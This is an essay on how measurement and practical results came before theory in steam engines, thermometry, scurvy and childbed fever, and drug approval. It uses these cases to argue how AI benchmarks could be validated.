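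Carnot worked out that there is a limit to how much work an engine can get from a given amount of heat, and that it depends only on the temperatures of the boiler and the condenser. His argument uses an ideal engine that can also run backwards, using work to move heat from the cold condenser to the hot boiler. If a better engine worked between the same two temperatures, it could drive the ideal engine backwards, return all the heat to the boiler and still have work left over. The pair would then run for ever without fuel, which Carnot took to be impossible. So no engine working between those temperatures can beat the ideal one, whatever its design.

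Carnot thought of heat as a fluid that passes through the engine without being used up, which is wrong, since some of the heat turns into work. Clausius and Thomson corrected this and kept the limit. In modern form, the largest share of the heat that an engine can turn into work is

1 − Tc/Th

where Th is the temperature of the steam and Tc that of the condenser, both on the absolute scale that Thomson introduced. With steam at 423 K (150°C) and a condenser at 313 K (40°C), the limit is 1 − 313/423, or about 26 per cent. This is roughly the temperature of the steam in the Cornish engines of the 1840s. Watt used steam at little more than 100°C, for which the limit is only about 16 per cent. The formula therefore helps explain why higher pressure was worth pursuing: steam at higher pressure is hotter.

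Comparing an engine with this limit requires converting its duty into an efficiency. Raising 100 million pounds by one foot takes about 136 megajoules. A Cornish bushel weighed 94 pounds, or 42.6 kg, and good Welsh coal gives off roughly 33 megajoules per kilogram, so a bushel contained about 1,400 megajoules. An engine that did this work on one bushel therefore had an efficiency of 136/1,400, or just under 10 per cent. Nuvolari's rule of thumb for average coal would give 15 per cent, but it holds only if a bushel contained about 900 megajoules, which seems too low for the high-quality coal that Cornwall used.

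Even the best engines turned only about a tenth of the coal's heat into useful work, while Carnot's limit at those temperatures was 26 per cent. Part of the gap was heat lost up the chimney and friction in the pumps, which the limit doesn't cover. Still, engineers could now see that there was room for improvement but that no engine could ever do three times as well at those temperatures, which they couldn't have learned from any number of recorded duties.

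In *An Account of Carnot's Theory of the Motive Power of Heat* (1849), Thomson wrote that a complete theory had to settle what heat does when it produces work and how much heat a given amount of work requires. Measuring an engine's duty roughly answered the second question for that engine.

A wrong theory could be worse than none. In 1838 G. H. Palmer used the fluid theory of heat to calculate that no steam engine could have a duty above 44 million. He concluded that the Cornish figures must be false, since they were "surpassing the limits Nature has assigned steam to perform". Yet in 1824 Carnot, who held the same theory, had cited a Cornish engine with a duty of 56 million.

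The Cornish engineer Arthur Woolf made a similar mistake. According to *The Pursuit of Efficiency and the Science of Steam* (2023), he believed that steam at 20 pounds per square inch would expand to twenty times its volume before it fell to atmospheric pressure, so he made one of his cylinders far too small. When the engine failed, he looked for a leak that didn't exist.

### Is machine learning alchemy?

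AI researchers have drawn on this history. In a speech accepting an award at the NIPS machine learning conference in 2017, Google researcher Ali Rahimi called machine learning "alchemy". According to Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight*, he meant that the field increasingly relied on tricks that work well but that people understand very poorly.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, called this insulting and wrong. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, he argued that inventions have almost always come before the theory that explains them, as the steam engine came before thermodynamics. Complaining about the lack of theory, he wrote, was "like criticizing James Watt for not being Carnot or Helmholtz". He also thought such criticism was dangerous, because researchers had once abandoned neural networks for over ten years, partly for lack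 of mathematical guarantees, although the networks worked.

In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi answered that he respected people who could build working systems by intuition. He wanted them to provide simple experiments and simple theorems so that newcomers could learn why things work, and he wasn't asking for mathematics for its own sake.

Thomas Krendl Gilbert, a machine ethicist, later objected to LeCun's comparison. He told VentureBeat that the earlier kinds of engineering had been "built atop natural science", so engineers understood the underlying mechanisms. An engineer can design a dam of any size because theory covers the basic dynamics. He said large language models are too big for anyone to know how to investigate them scientifically.

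LeCun is right that the steam engine came before thermodynamics. Quanta Magazine's *The Uselessness of Useful Knowledge* likewise describes the laws emerging from a long period of tinkering. But some of the relevant science came before the engine. Newcomen's engine condensed steam to create a partial vacuum, so that the weight of the atmosphere pushed the piston down. It followed several decades of research on air pressure by Torricelli, Pascal, Boyle and others. Nuvolari therefore thinks the familiar story of practice leading science fits only the first half of the nineteenth century.

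That supports Gilbert, but he is wrong if he means that steam engineers understood the mechanism well. They knew why the piston moved, but not how heat became work or what limited the process. Duty more than doubled during the decades when Palmer could still use a false theory to argue that the results were impossible.

Gilbert may well be right that AI developers have less science to build on than Newcomen had. That would make it harder for them to predict what a larger model will do, but it wouldn't mean they can't measure what the current one does.

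Rahimi's request fits the history at least as well as LeCun's reply does. Smeaton changed one part of his engine at a time, which is the sort of simple experiment Rahimi asked for. The resulting engine had a duty almost 70 per cent above the average he had found at Newcastle, and he had no theory of heat to guide him.

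## Thermometers: measuring a quantity before understanding it

Engineers who measured a steam engine's duty already understood pounds, feet and bushels. The people who built the first thermometers could see how far a liquid rose in a tube, but they had no other way to measure temperature. In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the historian and philosopher of science Hasok Chang describes how scientists built a trustworthy scale anyway. This is probably the best historical case for the view that measurement and theory develop together.

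### Chang's circle

Suppose a scientist wants to measure a quantity X, such as temperature, but can observe only another quantity Y, such as the height of a column of mercury. To work out X from Y, the scientist needs a law, X = f(Y). To test that law, the scientist must compare values of Y with the true values of X, which the thermometer was supposed to supply. Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement, from the Greek word for law.

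Thermometers containing different liquids can disagree even when each is marked at the freezing and boiling points of water and the space between is divided into 100 equal degrees. According to NYU lecture notes on the book *Inventing Temperature*, when a mercury thermometer reads 50, an alcohol one reads 44 and a water one reads 26. Equal divisions are correct only if the liquid expands by the same amount for each degree, so at most one of the three can be right, and nobody had a known true temperature to check them against.

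Engineers who doubted the reports of how much water a Cornish engine pumped could measure the water directly, but there was no similar way to check a thermometer.

### Sensation and fixed points

People first judged heat by touch, and they noticed that the liquid in a tube rose near things that felt hot. A tube with no numbers on it, called a thermoscope, shows which of two things is hotter but not by how much.

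Touch is a poor guide to temperature. If someone puts one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then both in lukewarm water, the lukewarm water feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second. Yet people first trusted thermoscopes because the readings mostly agreed with touch. Chang argues that a new standard has to agree with the old one fairly well, though not always, and can then correct it. In 1615, for example, Galileo's friend Sagredo used an early thermometer to show that well water is warmer in summer than in winter, although it feels colder in summer.

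Norsen (2010), in *Scientific Cumulativity and Conceptual Change*, objects that touch had never been mistaken, because it responds to several properties of an object, including its temperature, material and texture. A block of metal and a block of wood left outside overnight have the same temperature, but the metal feels colder. On this view, thermometers separated temperature from the other causes of felt warmth. This seems a better description of touch than Chang's, but on either account people used touch as a rough guide to build thermometers, then used thermometers to discover the limits of touch.

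To put numbers on a thermoscope, its maker needed fixed points, things that are always at the same temperature. Early candidates included melting butter, deep cellars and blood. A thermoscope is enough to test a candidate, because the liquid should reach the same mark every time if the point is fixed.

Boiling water did surprisingly badly on this test. Granados Mateo's *How scientists made temperature measurable* describes how the Royal Society set up a committee in 1776, when even the best thermometers disagreed by several degrees Fahrenheit about where water boiled. Air pressure was one reason and the vessel was another. In 1812 the chemist Joseph-Louis Gay-Lussac found that water boiled at 101.2°C in glass and 100.0°C in metal. Jean-André De Luc, a natural philosopher from Geneva, spent four weeks shaking a flask to get the air out of the water inside. The water then reached 112.2°C before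 boiling explosively.

The chemist Henry Cavendish recommended putting the thermometer in the steam instead, where the temperature varied much less. According to NYU's notes, steam can cool below the usual temperature without condensing if the air contains no dust, so it was lucky for this method that ordinary air nearly always contains some.

### De Luc's mixtures

Two fixed points don't settle what happens between them. In 1772 De Luc published a method for finding out. If someone mixes equal amounts of water at 0°C and 100°C in an insulated vessel, the mixture should be at 50°C, so a good thermometer should read 50. For other proportions, the calculated temperature is

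T = (m₁T₁ + m₂T₂) ÷ (m₁ + m₂)

where m₁ and m₂ are the amounts of water and T₁ and T₂ their temperatures. Three parts at 0°C and one part at 100°C should give 25°C.

De Luc used a scale on which water boiled at 80, so the halfway temperature was 40. At that temperature, the mercury thermometer read 38.6, olive oil 37.8, alcohol 33.7 and water 19.2. De Luc concluded that nature had given us mercury for making thermometers.

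The method assumes that water needs the same amount of heat to warm by one degree at every temperature. Suppose instead that a kilogram of water needs 1 unit of heat for each degree below 50°C and 1.1 units for each degree above. If a kilogram at 100°C is mixed with a kilogram at 0°C, the hot water gives off 55 units as it cools to 50°C, but the cold water takes in only 50 as it warms to 50°C. The remaining 5 units warm the mixture to about 52.3°C, so a thermometer that read exactly 50 would be wrong.

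The chemist John Dalton made this objection in 1808. His theory of heat implied that the true temperature of a mixture was higher than De Luc had calculated, while the mineralogist René-Just Haüy's theory implied that it was lower. An experiment to decide between them would have to measure how much heat it takes to warm water at different temperatures, which requires a thermometer that everyone already trusts.

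### Regnault's demand for agreement

The French experimenter Henri Victor Regnault required only that thermometers of the same type give the same reading in the same conditions. He did not try to prove that any thermometer showed the true temperature. If two of them differ, at least one must be wrong, since a thing can't have two temperatures at once. This test requires hardly any theory of heat.

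Mercury thermometers failed the test because their readings depended on the glass. The table, calculated from figures Regnault published in 1847, shows how many degrees Celsius each one read above or below an air thermometer.

| Air thermometer reads | Ordinary glass | Swedish glass | Green glass | Choisy-le-Roi crystal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150°C | −0.20 | +0.15 | +0.30 | +0.40 |
| 200°C | −0.30 | +0.50 | +0.80 | +1.25 |
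| 250°C | +0.05 | +1.44 | +1.85 | +3.00 |
| 300°C | +1.08 | No figure | No figure | +5.72 |
| 350°C | +4.00 | No figure | No figure | +10.50 |

At 350°C, two mercury thermometers disagreed by 6.5 degrees. Air thermometers agreed much more closely. Regnault compared two that held air at quite different densities, and their readings never differed by more than 0.3 degrees between 0°C and 340°C. But a thermometer that used sulphurous acid gas, now called sulphur dioxide, read almost 3 degrees lower than an air thermometer at about 320°C.

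Agreement of this kind can't show that a reading is correct, since every air thermometer could be wrong in the same way. Regnault was partly lucky that the test singled out one common type. Two types could each have passed it and still disagreed with each other, or every type could have failed.

### Thomson's absolute scale

Thomson thought Regnault had solved the practical problem but not the theoretical one, because the air scale still depended on one particular substance. In *On an Absolute Thermometric Scale* (1848), he called the scale "an arbitrary series of numbered points of reference".

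To avoid relying on a particular substance, Thomson used Carnot's finding that the work an ideal engine gets from a given amount of heat depends only on the two temperatures it runs between. He defined the degree so that one unit of heat passing through an ideal engine from a body at T degrees to a body at T − 1 does the same work whatever T is, just as a pound of water does the same work on a waterwheel for each foot it falls. The air thermometer's degrees were unequal by this standard, because a degree near the top of its scale yielded less work than one near the bottom.

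In 1848 Thomson still shared Carnot's mistaken view of heat. James Joule's experiments changed his mind, and in 1854 he defined a different scale, on which

T₁ ÷ T₂ = Q₁ ÷ Q₂

Here Q₁ is the heat that an ideal engine takes in at the higher temperature T₁, and Q₂ is the heat it gives out at the lower temperature T₂. The engine turns the difference, Q₁ − Q₂, into work. The work as a share of the heat taken in is 1 − Q₂/Q₁, which equals 1 − T₂/T₁. This is the limit on a steam engine's efficiency.

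Nobody can build an ideal engine, so Thomson still had to connect the definition to real instruments. He and Joule forced gases through a porous plug and measured the small changes in temperature. Physicists could use such results to work out how far a real gas thermometer departs from the absolute scale and correct its readings.

### How a rough standard corrects itself

Joule and Thomson had to use ordinary thermometers to collect the data for correcting ordinary thermometers. Chang calls this kind of process epistemic iteration, in which each stage of knowledge builds and improves on the last and may correct earlier ones. According to NYU's notes, Chang compares it to looking through scratched glasses and seeing the scratches on them.

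Regnault similarly used a mercury thermometer to estimate the temperature of the air in his air thermometer's thin connecting tubes, although his own tests had discredited mercury. This was reasonable because the tubes held little air, and mercury thermometers agreed well with air thermometers between 0°C and 100°C.

A rough standard can also be badly wrong. In the eighteenth century the potter Josiah Wedgwood wanted to measure the temperature of kilns hot enough to boil mercury and melt glass. He measured how much pieces of clay shrank in the heat and assumed that the shrinkage was proportional to the temperature. When he converted his scale to Fahrenheit, one furnace came out at 21,877°F, more than twice as hot as the surface of the Sun.

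The chemist John Frederic Daniell later showed that Wedgwood's scale was wrong, though he had no trustworthy thermometer for such heat. The scale put the melting point of silver at about four and a half times the temperature of a visible red heat, but anyone who had worked with silver crucibles knew that silver melts soon after it glows bright red, with little extra fuel. According to NYU's notes on Chang's account, the other methods of measuring high temperatures had foundations as weak as Wedgwood's, but their results agreed with each other and not with his.

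Philosophers disagree about what this kind of agreement proves. Chang holds that scientists can judge progress by precision, consistency and similar virtues, but not by closeness to the truth, because they can never compare a reading with the real temperature. In *Epistemic Loops and Measurement Realism*, Isaac (2019) replies that when methods based on different theories give the same number, the number reflects a stable feature of the world. Isaac's main example is Avogadro's constant, the number of particles in a standard amount of a substance. Physicists got similar values from the jiggling of tiny particles in a liquid, the charge on oil drops and the blue of the sky.

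Isaac's argument is strongest when the methods have little in common. Two air thermometers could easily share an error, but it is much harder to see how measurements using oil drops and measurements using the sky could. Chang and Isaac both accept that later thermometers are better than earlier ones, so the dispute doesn't affect whether people can recognise an improvement.

### Bridgman's operationalism

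The physicist Percy Bridgman proposed a simpler way out of the circle. In *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927), he wrote that a concept is "nothing more than a set of operations". If temperature is simply whatever a mercury thermometer reads, there is no hidden quantity from which the reading could differ.

Bridgman had practical reasons for thinking this way. According to Chang's entry *Operationalism* (2009) in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bridgman produced pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone before him, and the existing gauges broke down. So he had to invent new ones, and couldn't assume they measured the same thing. He made the same point about length. Measuring a room with a ruler and measuring the distance to the Moon with light are different operations, so strictly speaking they involve different concepts.

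On this view, a mercury thermometer and an air thermometer would measure two different quantities, so a disagreement between them would not be an error. Every measuring method would also be valid by definition, so there would be no point in asking whether one is valid. The philosopher Carl Hempel objected that science would end up with an unmanageable number of concepts of length and temperature, when one of its aims is to find simple laws that connect many observations.

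Bridgman allowed scientists to use one name for two operations if the results agreed wherever both could be carried out, but only as a practical convenience. He later admitted that equating meaning with operations went too far. But he was right to worry that a scale that works in one range may be meaningless in another, as Wedgwood's was.

An operationalist about AI would say that a score on Humanity's Last Exam measures only the ability to do well on that exam. This claim is safe, but it gives no reason to expect the model to do well on a different exam. When testers replace a benchmark that has become too easy with a harder one, they face the same problem Bridgman did when his gauges broke. They should at least check that the old and new tests rank models in the same order over the range where both work.

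### What carries over to AI

*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales (2026)* argues that scientists had to invent temperature as a construct, and that nothing in principle prevents researchers from doing the same for cognitive capabilities. Perrier also draws on the history of measurement, but thinks that AI testing still lacks the formal foundations that physics and psychology have.

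Regnault's test is the easiest part of this history to apply to AI benchmarks. Without any theory of reasoning, testers could write several sets of questions to the same specification and check whether each model gets about the same score on all of them. If the scores differed by more than chance allows, the benchmark would have failed as a mercury thermometer did. If they matched, the sets would probably be measuring the same thing, but testers would still have to find out what it was.

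Testers can also improve AI benchmarks by iteration. When several strong models give the same answer to a question and it differs from the answer key, testers have good reason to check the key, even if they used that key to identify the strong models.

Benchmarks may still be closer to thermoscopes than to thermometers. A higher score can show that one model is better than another at a set of tasks, but a gain of 8 points near the top of the scale may be a larger or smaller improvement than 8 points near the bottom. Unlike the boiling point of water, a model's score can also rise when the questions are published.

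The most serious objection is that temperature is a single quantity and AI ability may not be. Bodies left in contact reach the same temperature. If a thermometer and a block of iron sit in the same water bath until both stop warming or cooling, moving the thermometer to the iron won't change its reading. This holds whatever the bodies are made of, and people could observe it before they had a temperature scale. It gave them good reason to think their different instruments were responding to the same quantity.

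Mercury and alcohol thermometers gave different numbers but the same answer about which of two baths was hotter, whereas two AI tests can rank the same models in opposite orders. Suppose model A answers 80% of mathematics questions and 40% of law questions, while model B answers 60% of each. On a test that is 70% mathematics and 30% law, A scores 68% and B scores 60%. If the proportions are reversed, A scores 52% and B scores 60%. Neither test is faulty, and no amount of iteration will show which model is better overall.

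Psychologists have had a version of this argument about their own tests. In *Is Quantitative Measurement in the Human Sciences Doomed?*, Larroulet Philippi asks whether measures such as depression scales could develop the way thermoscopes developed into thermometers. Pessimists answer that better instruments won't help if the attributes themselves aren't quantities. Denny Borsboom and Gideon Mellenbergh reply, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*, that researchers can assume an attribute is a quantity, build a statistical model on that assumption and see whether people's answers fit it.

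AI researchers can do the same. Agreement between benchmarks, like the general factor in human tests, would be some evidence of a common quantity. But it would be less convincing than bodies coming to the same temperature, because models that do well on many tests might just have had more training of every kind.

Some attributes may be too varied to measure with one number. Nancy Cartwright and Rosa Runhardt argue that concepts such as poverty need several measures, chosen to suit the purpose. General AI ability could well be like this. A narrower ability, such as adding long numbers without a calculator, is a much better candidate for a single scale, because testers can check whether models fail more often as the numbers get longer.

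## Scurvy and childbed fever: remedies found before causes

A doctor can often tell whether a remedy works without anything as precise as a thermometer, because patients visibly recover or die. In 1747 the Scottish naval surgeon James Lind compared six treatments for scurvy, 185 years before chemists isolated vitamin C. In 1847 the Hungarian doctor Ignaz Semmelweis sharply reduced deaths from childbed fever in a Vienna hospital, about thirty years before scientists identified the bacteria responsible. But the British navy later lost the remedy for scurvy without noticing, because nobody knew why it worked.

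### Lind's twelve sailors

Scurvy makes the gums swell and the teeth loosen, and it eventually kills. It comes from a lack of vitamin C, which people have to get from food. *Of the prevention of the scurvy*, a chapter of Lind's 1753 treatise, describes how he chose twelve sailors with scurvy aboard the *Salisbury* whose cases were as similar as he could find. They lay in the same part of the ship and ate the same basic diet, and he gave each pair a different treatment.

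| Daily treatment | What Lind reported |
|---|---|
| Two oranges and a lemon | One man fit for duty after six days, the other well enough to nurse the rest |
| A quart of cider | Some improvement in gums, strength and appetite after two weeks |
| Elixir of vitriol (dilute sulphuric acid) | Cleaner mouths from gargling with it, but no other benefit |
| Vinegar | No remarkable change |
| Sea water | No remarkable change |
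| A paste of garlic, mustard seed, radish root and resins | No remarkable change |

The fruit ran out after six days, while the other treatments went on for two weeks.

Two men per treatment is very few. If none of the treatments had done anything, there would still have been a 1 in 11 chance that the two men who recovered best shared a treatment, and a 1 in 66 chance that they were the two who ate fruit. The second figure is fairer if Lind already expected fruit to work best, and he had some reason to. In 1600, for example, four English ships sailed for the East. Scurvy killed 105 men on three of them, but the crew of the fourth, who had lemon juice every day, stayed healthy. The nutrition scientist Harriette Chick describes this and several similar cases in *Early Investigations of Scurvy and the Antiscorbutic Vitamin* (1953).

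Lind also gave the sea water to two of his sickest patients, which biased the comparison against it, and he didn't say how he assigned the others. Modern trials use many more patients and assign them at random. There is also some doubt about whether the trial took place as he described it. Sutton (2003), in *Putrid gums and 'Dead Men's Cloaths'*, found almost no sickness in the ship's muster roll until the ship returned to Plymouth. The case for citrus fruit doesn't depend on Lind's account, since other people saw the same effect before and after him.

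Lind concluded that oranges and lemons were the most effective remedies for scurvy at sea. But he thought scurvy was a disease of faulty digestion with several causes, including bad air and lack of exercise. *James Lind's Treatise of the Scurvy (1753)* (2002) argues that Lind's trial seems much less decisive in the context of the whole book, and that he remained baffled by the disease. The trial takes up only four of the book's 450 pages, according to the James Lind Library's *Who was James Lind?*, which adds that he was reluctant to recommend treatments he couldn't explain.

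### Why the navy waited until 1795

Ulrich Tröhler's history for the James Lind Library offers explanations other than official stupidity for the 42-year delay after Lind's book. The navy's medical board was receiving a great many proposals for curing scurvy besides Lind's, and fresh fruit was expensive and went bad on long voyages.

Lind proposed heating the juice in a pan of nearly boiling water for several hours until it became a syrup, called a rob, which he said would keep for years. Hughes, in *James Lind and the Cure of Scurvy* (1975), followed the recipe and measured the vitamin C. Half was lost during heating, and 87% was gone after four weeks. A tablespoon of four-week-old rob would still have contained about 9 milligrams, which may be just enough for a day, but sailors needed it most after months at sea. Lind also recommended bottled gooseberries and pickled onions, but Hughes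 found no vitamin C in either.

Lind had tested fresh fruit and then recommended preparations he hadn't tested in the same way. Captains and surgeons who tried the rob, a concentrated citrus juice, were unimpressed, and their experience counted against citrus in general.

Malt was a cheaper alternative. Captain James Cook carried it on his voyage of 1772–75, lost only one man to illness, and recommended malt to the Royal Society. But he had also carried sauerkraut and collected fresh vegetables wherever he landed, so nobody could tell from his success which of these had worked.

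In the 1790s a naval voyage to Madras gave much clearer evidence. The sailors had lemon juice every day and arrived without scurvy after 23 weeks (Chick) or 19 weeks (Tröhler). Gilbert Blane, a doctor on the medical board, used this result to persuade the navy to issue lemon juice generally in 1795. The naval hospital at Haslar admitted 1,457 scurvy patients in 1780 and two from 1806 to 1810. Other improvements in sailors' lives may explain some of that fall, but hardly all of it.

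### How the navy lost the remedy

Nobody knew what in lemon juice prevented scurvy, and many people thought it was the acid. Trotter reported in *Dr. Trotter, on Citric Acid* (1800) that crystals of citric acid cured scurvy as well as fresh fruit did. Pure citric acid contains no vitamin C, so his patients must have recovered for some other reason, perhaps because they were also eating fresh food. Lind's trial had already produced evidence against the acid theory, since two of the acids he tested, vinegar and dilute sulphuric acid, had cured no one.

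Around 1860 the navy replaced Mediterranean lemons with West Indian limes. The main reason, according to the blog Idle Words (2010), was to buy from British plantations. People also used "lemon" and "lime" interchangeably. Limes are more acidic, so on the acid theory they should have worked better.

Limes worked much worse than lemons. *The relative content of antiscorbutic principle in limes and lemons* (1918) reported that fresh lime juice was about a quarter as potent as fresh lemon juice. One monkey developed severe scurvy on a small daily dose of lime juice and recovered on the same dose of lemon juice. The preserved lime juice that sailors drank was useless. It had often stood in open tanks and passed through copper pipes, and both air and copper destroy vitamin C.

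For years hardly anyone noticed, because steamships had shortened voyages and sailors seldom went long without fresh food. Then in 1875 the navy sent two ships towards the North Pole under George Nares. The following spring, parties left the ships to pull sledges across the ice, and one had scurvy within about ten days.

A committee of inquiry blamed Nares for leaving lime juice out of the sledging rations. The chemist and politician Lyon Playfair told Parliament that 58 of the 60 men who fell ill had been in the sledging parties, which seemed to support the committee's finding (Hansard, *Navy report of the Arctic Committee*). But the sledgers had also worked much harder than the men on the ships, in worse cold and on different food. Scurvy usually takes at least four months to appear, so the men must already have been running short of vitamin C on board, when they were drinking lime juice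 every day.

The navy's records contained a better comparison. An expedition that left in 1850 with lemon juice had spent two years in the Arctic with very little scurvy, but nobody made the connection until about 1918. Playfair instead proposed that sailors carry lozenges of lime juice, concentrated as Lind had suggested, although limes were the wrong fruit and concentrating juice to preserve it had already failed.

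After the Nares expedition, doctors began to doubt that citrus juice had ever worked. Some decided that scurvy came from tainted meat, and an expedition to Franz Josef Land in 1894–97 seemed to prove them right. The men who ate fresh bear meat stayed well without lime juice, while the crew who lived on salted and tinned meat got scurvy despite drinking it. But fresh meat contains vitamin C, and the preserved meat and lime juice contained hardly any. Robert Falcon Scott relied on the tainted-meat theory when he planned the food for his Antarctic expeditions, and Chick had little doubt that Scott and his companions had scurvy when they died in 1912.

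### Guinea pigs and vitamin C

In 1907 the Norwegian scientists Axel Holst and Theodor Frølich fed guinea pigs only grain, and the animals developed a disease much like human scurvy. Fresh cabbage or fruit juice cured it. Their choice of animal was lucky, since rats make their own vitamin C and would not have developed scurvy.

Researchers could now measure how well a food protected against scurvy without knowing what was in it. During the First World War, Chick and others gave groups of guinea pigs different amounts of each food to find the smallest daily dose that kept them well. Raw cabbage was about as good as lemon juice, weight for weight, but it lost over 93% of its value if they dried it at a low temperature and stored it for two or three weeks. By the time chemists isolated vitamin C in 1932, researchers had used these tests to answer most of the navy's practical questions.

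They also made a reliable version of Lind's syrup possible. In 1930–31 the explorer Augustine Courtauld spent seven months in Greenland with a daily spoonful of carefully concentrated lemon juice as his only source of vitamin C. He stayed in perfect health, and the juice he brought home was as potent as when he left.

### Semmelweis's two clinics

Childbed fever is an infection that used to kill many women within days of giving birth. Vienna's General Hospital had two maternity clinics, and from 1840 medical students trained in the first and midwives in the second. The hospital admitted women to the clinics on alternate days, so a woman's clinic depended mostly on when she went into labour. The two groups were therefore much more alike than they would have been if the women had chosen their clinics.

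From 1841 to 1846, 9.9% of the mothers in the first clinic died, compared with 3.9% in the second. Semmelweis, who became an assistant in the first clinic in 1846, published these figures in his 1861 book on the causes and prevention of childbed fever.

He used the comparison to reject one explanation after another. Bad air over the city would have affected both clinics. Overcrowding couldn't be the reason, because the second clinic was more crowded. Women in the first clinic gave birth lying on their backs, so he had them lie on their sides as in the second, but this made no difference. Some people blamed the fear caused by a priest who walked through the first clinic's wards ringing a bell on his way to the dying. The priest agreed to come quietly by another route, but the deaths continued.

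In March 1847 Semmelweis's colleague Jakob Kolletschka died after a student's knife pricked his finger during an autopsy. Kolletschka's body showed the same damage as those of women with childbed fever. Doctors and students in the first clinic often came straight from dissecting corpses to examine women in labour, unlike the midwives in the second. Semmelweis concluded that the doctors and students were carrying particles from the corpses on their hands. In mid-May he made everyone wash in a chlorine solution, which he chose because it removed the smell of the corpses.

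| First clinic | Births | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1841–46 | 20,042 | 1,989 | 9.9% |
| January–March 1847 | 928 | 27 | 2.9% |
| April 1847 | 312 | 57 | 18.3% |
| May 1847 (washing began) | 294 | 36 | 12.2% |
| June–December 1847 | 1,841 | 56 | 3.0% |
| 1848 | 3,556 | 45 | 1.3% |

The well-known fall from 18.3% in April to 2.2% in June isn't the best evidence, because April was an unusually bad month. The death rate in the first three months of the year, before anyone washed in chlorine, was about the same as in the last seven. Semmelweis explained the low early rate by pointing out that the clinic had recently halved its number of students, so fewer contaminated hands had touched the patients. That may be right, but he thought of this explanation afterwards.

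The comparison with the second clinic is more convincing. For six years the first clinic's death rate had been about two and a half times the second's. In 1848, the first full year of handwashing, the rate was 1.3% in both.

Semmelweis's first idea of the cause was too narrow. In October 1847 the staff washed in chlorine when they entered the ward, but used only soap between patients. They first examined a woman whose cancer of the womb was discharging pus, and eleven of the twelve women then in labour died. Semmelweis decided that any decaying matter could cause the disease, whether from a corpse or a living person, and he ordered chlorine washing between patients as well.

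### Why many doctors resisted

Historians disagree about why so many doctors rejected these results. Sherwin Nuland, a surgeon who wrote a life of Semmelweis, puts much of the blame on Semmelweis himself, who did few experiments, took fourteen years to publish a full account, and later wrote open letters calling his opponents murderers. K. Codell Carter, who translated that account into English, stresses Semmelweis's claim that every case had the same cause, at a time when most doctors thought the disease had many. The philosopher Donald Gillies argues that Semmelweis's theory didn't fit either of the accepted explanations of how diseases spread, through bad air or from one sick person to another.

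These explanations are compatible, and the early objections support more than one of them. The Copenhagen obstetrician Carl Levy complained in 1848 that a few months of figures proved little, because death rates had always fluctuated. This was a fair criticism at the time, though the results for the whole of 1848 largely resolved it. He also objected to the mechanism, because he thought the traces of matter left on a doctor's hands were far too small to kill anyone. Nobody could answer this objection properly until scientists understood that bacteria multiply inside the body.

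Levy could have accepted that washing saved lives while doubting Semmelweis's explanation. Semmelweis made this harder by presenting the two as a single discovery.

### Keeping an effect when conditions change

In both cases, people established that a remedy worked without knowing why. Good comparisons were enough to show that lemon juice prevented scurvy and chlorine washing prevented childbed fever. The failures came when the remedy or the circumstances changed. Lind heated the juice, the navy bought limes instead of lemons, and a patient with cancer arrived on a ward where the staff were guarding only against contamination from corpses.

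*Causality and scientific explanation of artificial intelligence systems in biomedicine* lists questions that a successful scurvy trial left open, such as why boiling or contact with copper ruined the juice and why lemons worked better than limes. Answering them took some knowledge of the cause, but much less than a full explanation. It was enough to know that fresh food contains something that prevents scurvy, that heat, air and copper destroy it, and that some fruits have more of it than others. The guinea-pig experiments established nearly all of this before anyone knew what the substance was.

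The navy could also have managed without a theory of the cause by repeating the test after every change. But nobody can test every change, so someone has to decide which ones matter. An official who thought limes were just a sourer kind of lemon had no reason to ask for a new trial. The acid theory did more harm here than having no theory, because it made the change look like an improvement.

The same distinction applies to an AI model that solves 80% of a set of mathematics problems with a particular prompt and a tool for running code. Repeated runs can establish that result for those conditions, but not that the model will do as well with a different prompt, without the tool, or on problems from another source. Testers could rerun the test after each change, but they need some idea of what produces the score to know which changes are likely to affect it. If the score falls to 50% without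 the tool, the result depends heavily on running code, so a company that switches to a cheaper tool should test the model again.

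## Drug approval: proof of effect without a known mechanism

Lind and Semmelweis tested remedies by comparing groups of patients, and drug regulators now require similar comparisons by law. Since 1962, companies have had to show that a new drug works before selling it in the United States, but they don't have to explain how it works. Drug approval is the most fully developed application of the view that a controlled comparison is enough to establish an effect.

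### Three drugs that worked without an explanation

Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899. In 1971 the pharmacologist John Vane showed that aspirin stops the body from making prostaglandins, substances that contribute to pain, fever and swelling. Biochemists then found that the drug permanently disables an enzyme the body uses to make them. Blood clotting depends partly on the same enzyme, which explains why a small daily dose makes clots less likely.

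The Australian psychiatrist John Cade reported in 1949 that lithium calmed patients with mania. He had tried it partly because it made guinea pigs sluggish, though the dose may have been making them ill. Psychiatrists still prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder. Researchers know that it blocks several enzymes in brain cells, but they do not yet know which of these effects steadies mood.

General anaesthetics are the closest of the three to the problem of measuring minds. In 1846 the dentist William Morton demonstrated ether to surgeons in Boston. Pharmacologists now know that most anaesthetics act on proteins in the membranes of nerve cells, and that many strengthen the signals that reduce those cells' activity, but nobody has a settled account of how this makes a person lose consciousness.

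Anaesthetists can measure the strength of an anaesthetic gas without knowing its mechanism, by finding the concentration at which half of patients don't move when a surgeon makes a cut. This works well for choosing a dose, but it isn't a direct measure of consciousness. Moving in response to the cut is a reflex that depends largely on the spinal cord, and a patient who has had a muscle relaxant may lie still while awake.

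### How researchers find new drugs

A known mechanism can still help people find drugs. Researchers often start from a target, usually a protein they think drives a disease, and look for a substance that acts on it. They can instead test many substances on cells or animals and keep those that have the effect they want, whether or not anyone knows why.

From 1999 to 2008, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved 75 drugs that were the first to work in a particular way. Of these, 50 were small molecules, a category that includes most pills. Researchers found 28 of the 50 by looking for an effect and only 17 by starting from a target, although most of the industry was focusing on targets at the time. Starting from a target was more successful for later drugs that worked in the same way as earlier ones. It led to 83 of these 164 drugs, while looking for an effect led to 30.

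*The discovery of first-in-class drugs* (2014) extended the period to 2013 and got a different result: 78 of 113 first-in-class drugs were target-based. This is partly because its total includes biologics, such as antibodies, which researchers usually design to act on a known target. If all 25 biologics among the earlier 75 drugs count as target-based, target-based drugs lead by 42 to 28 in the earlier period too. So these counts don't show that drug companies do better by ignoring mechanisms.

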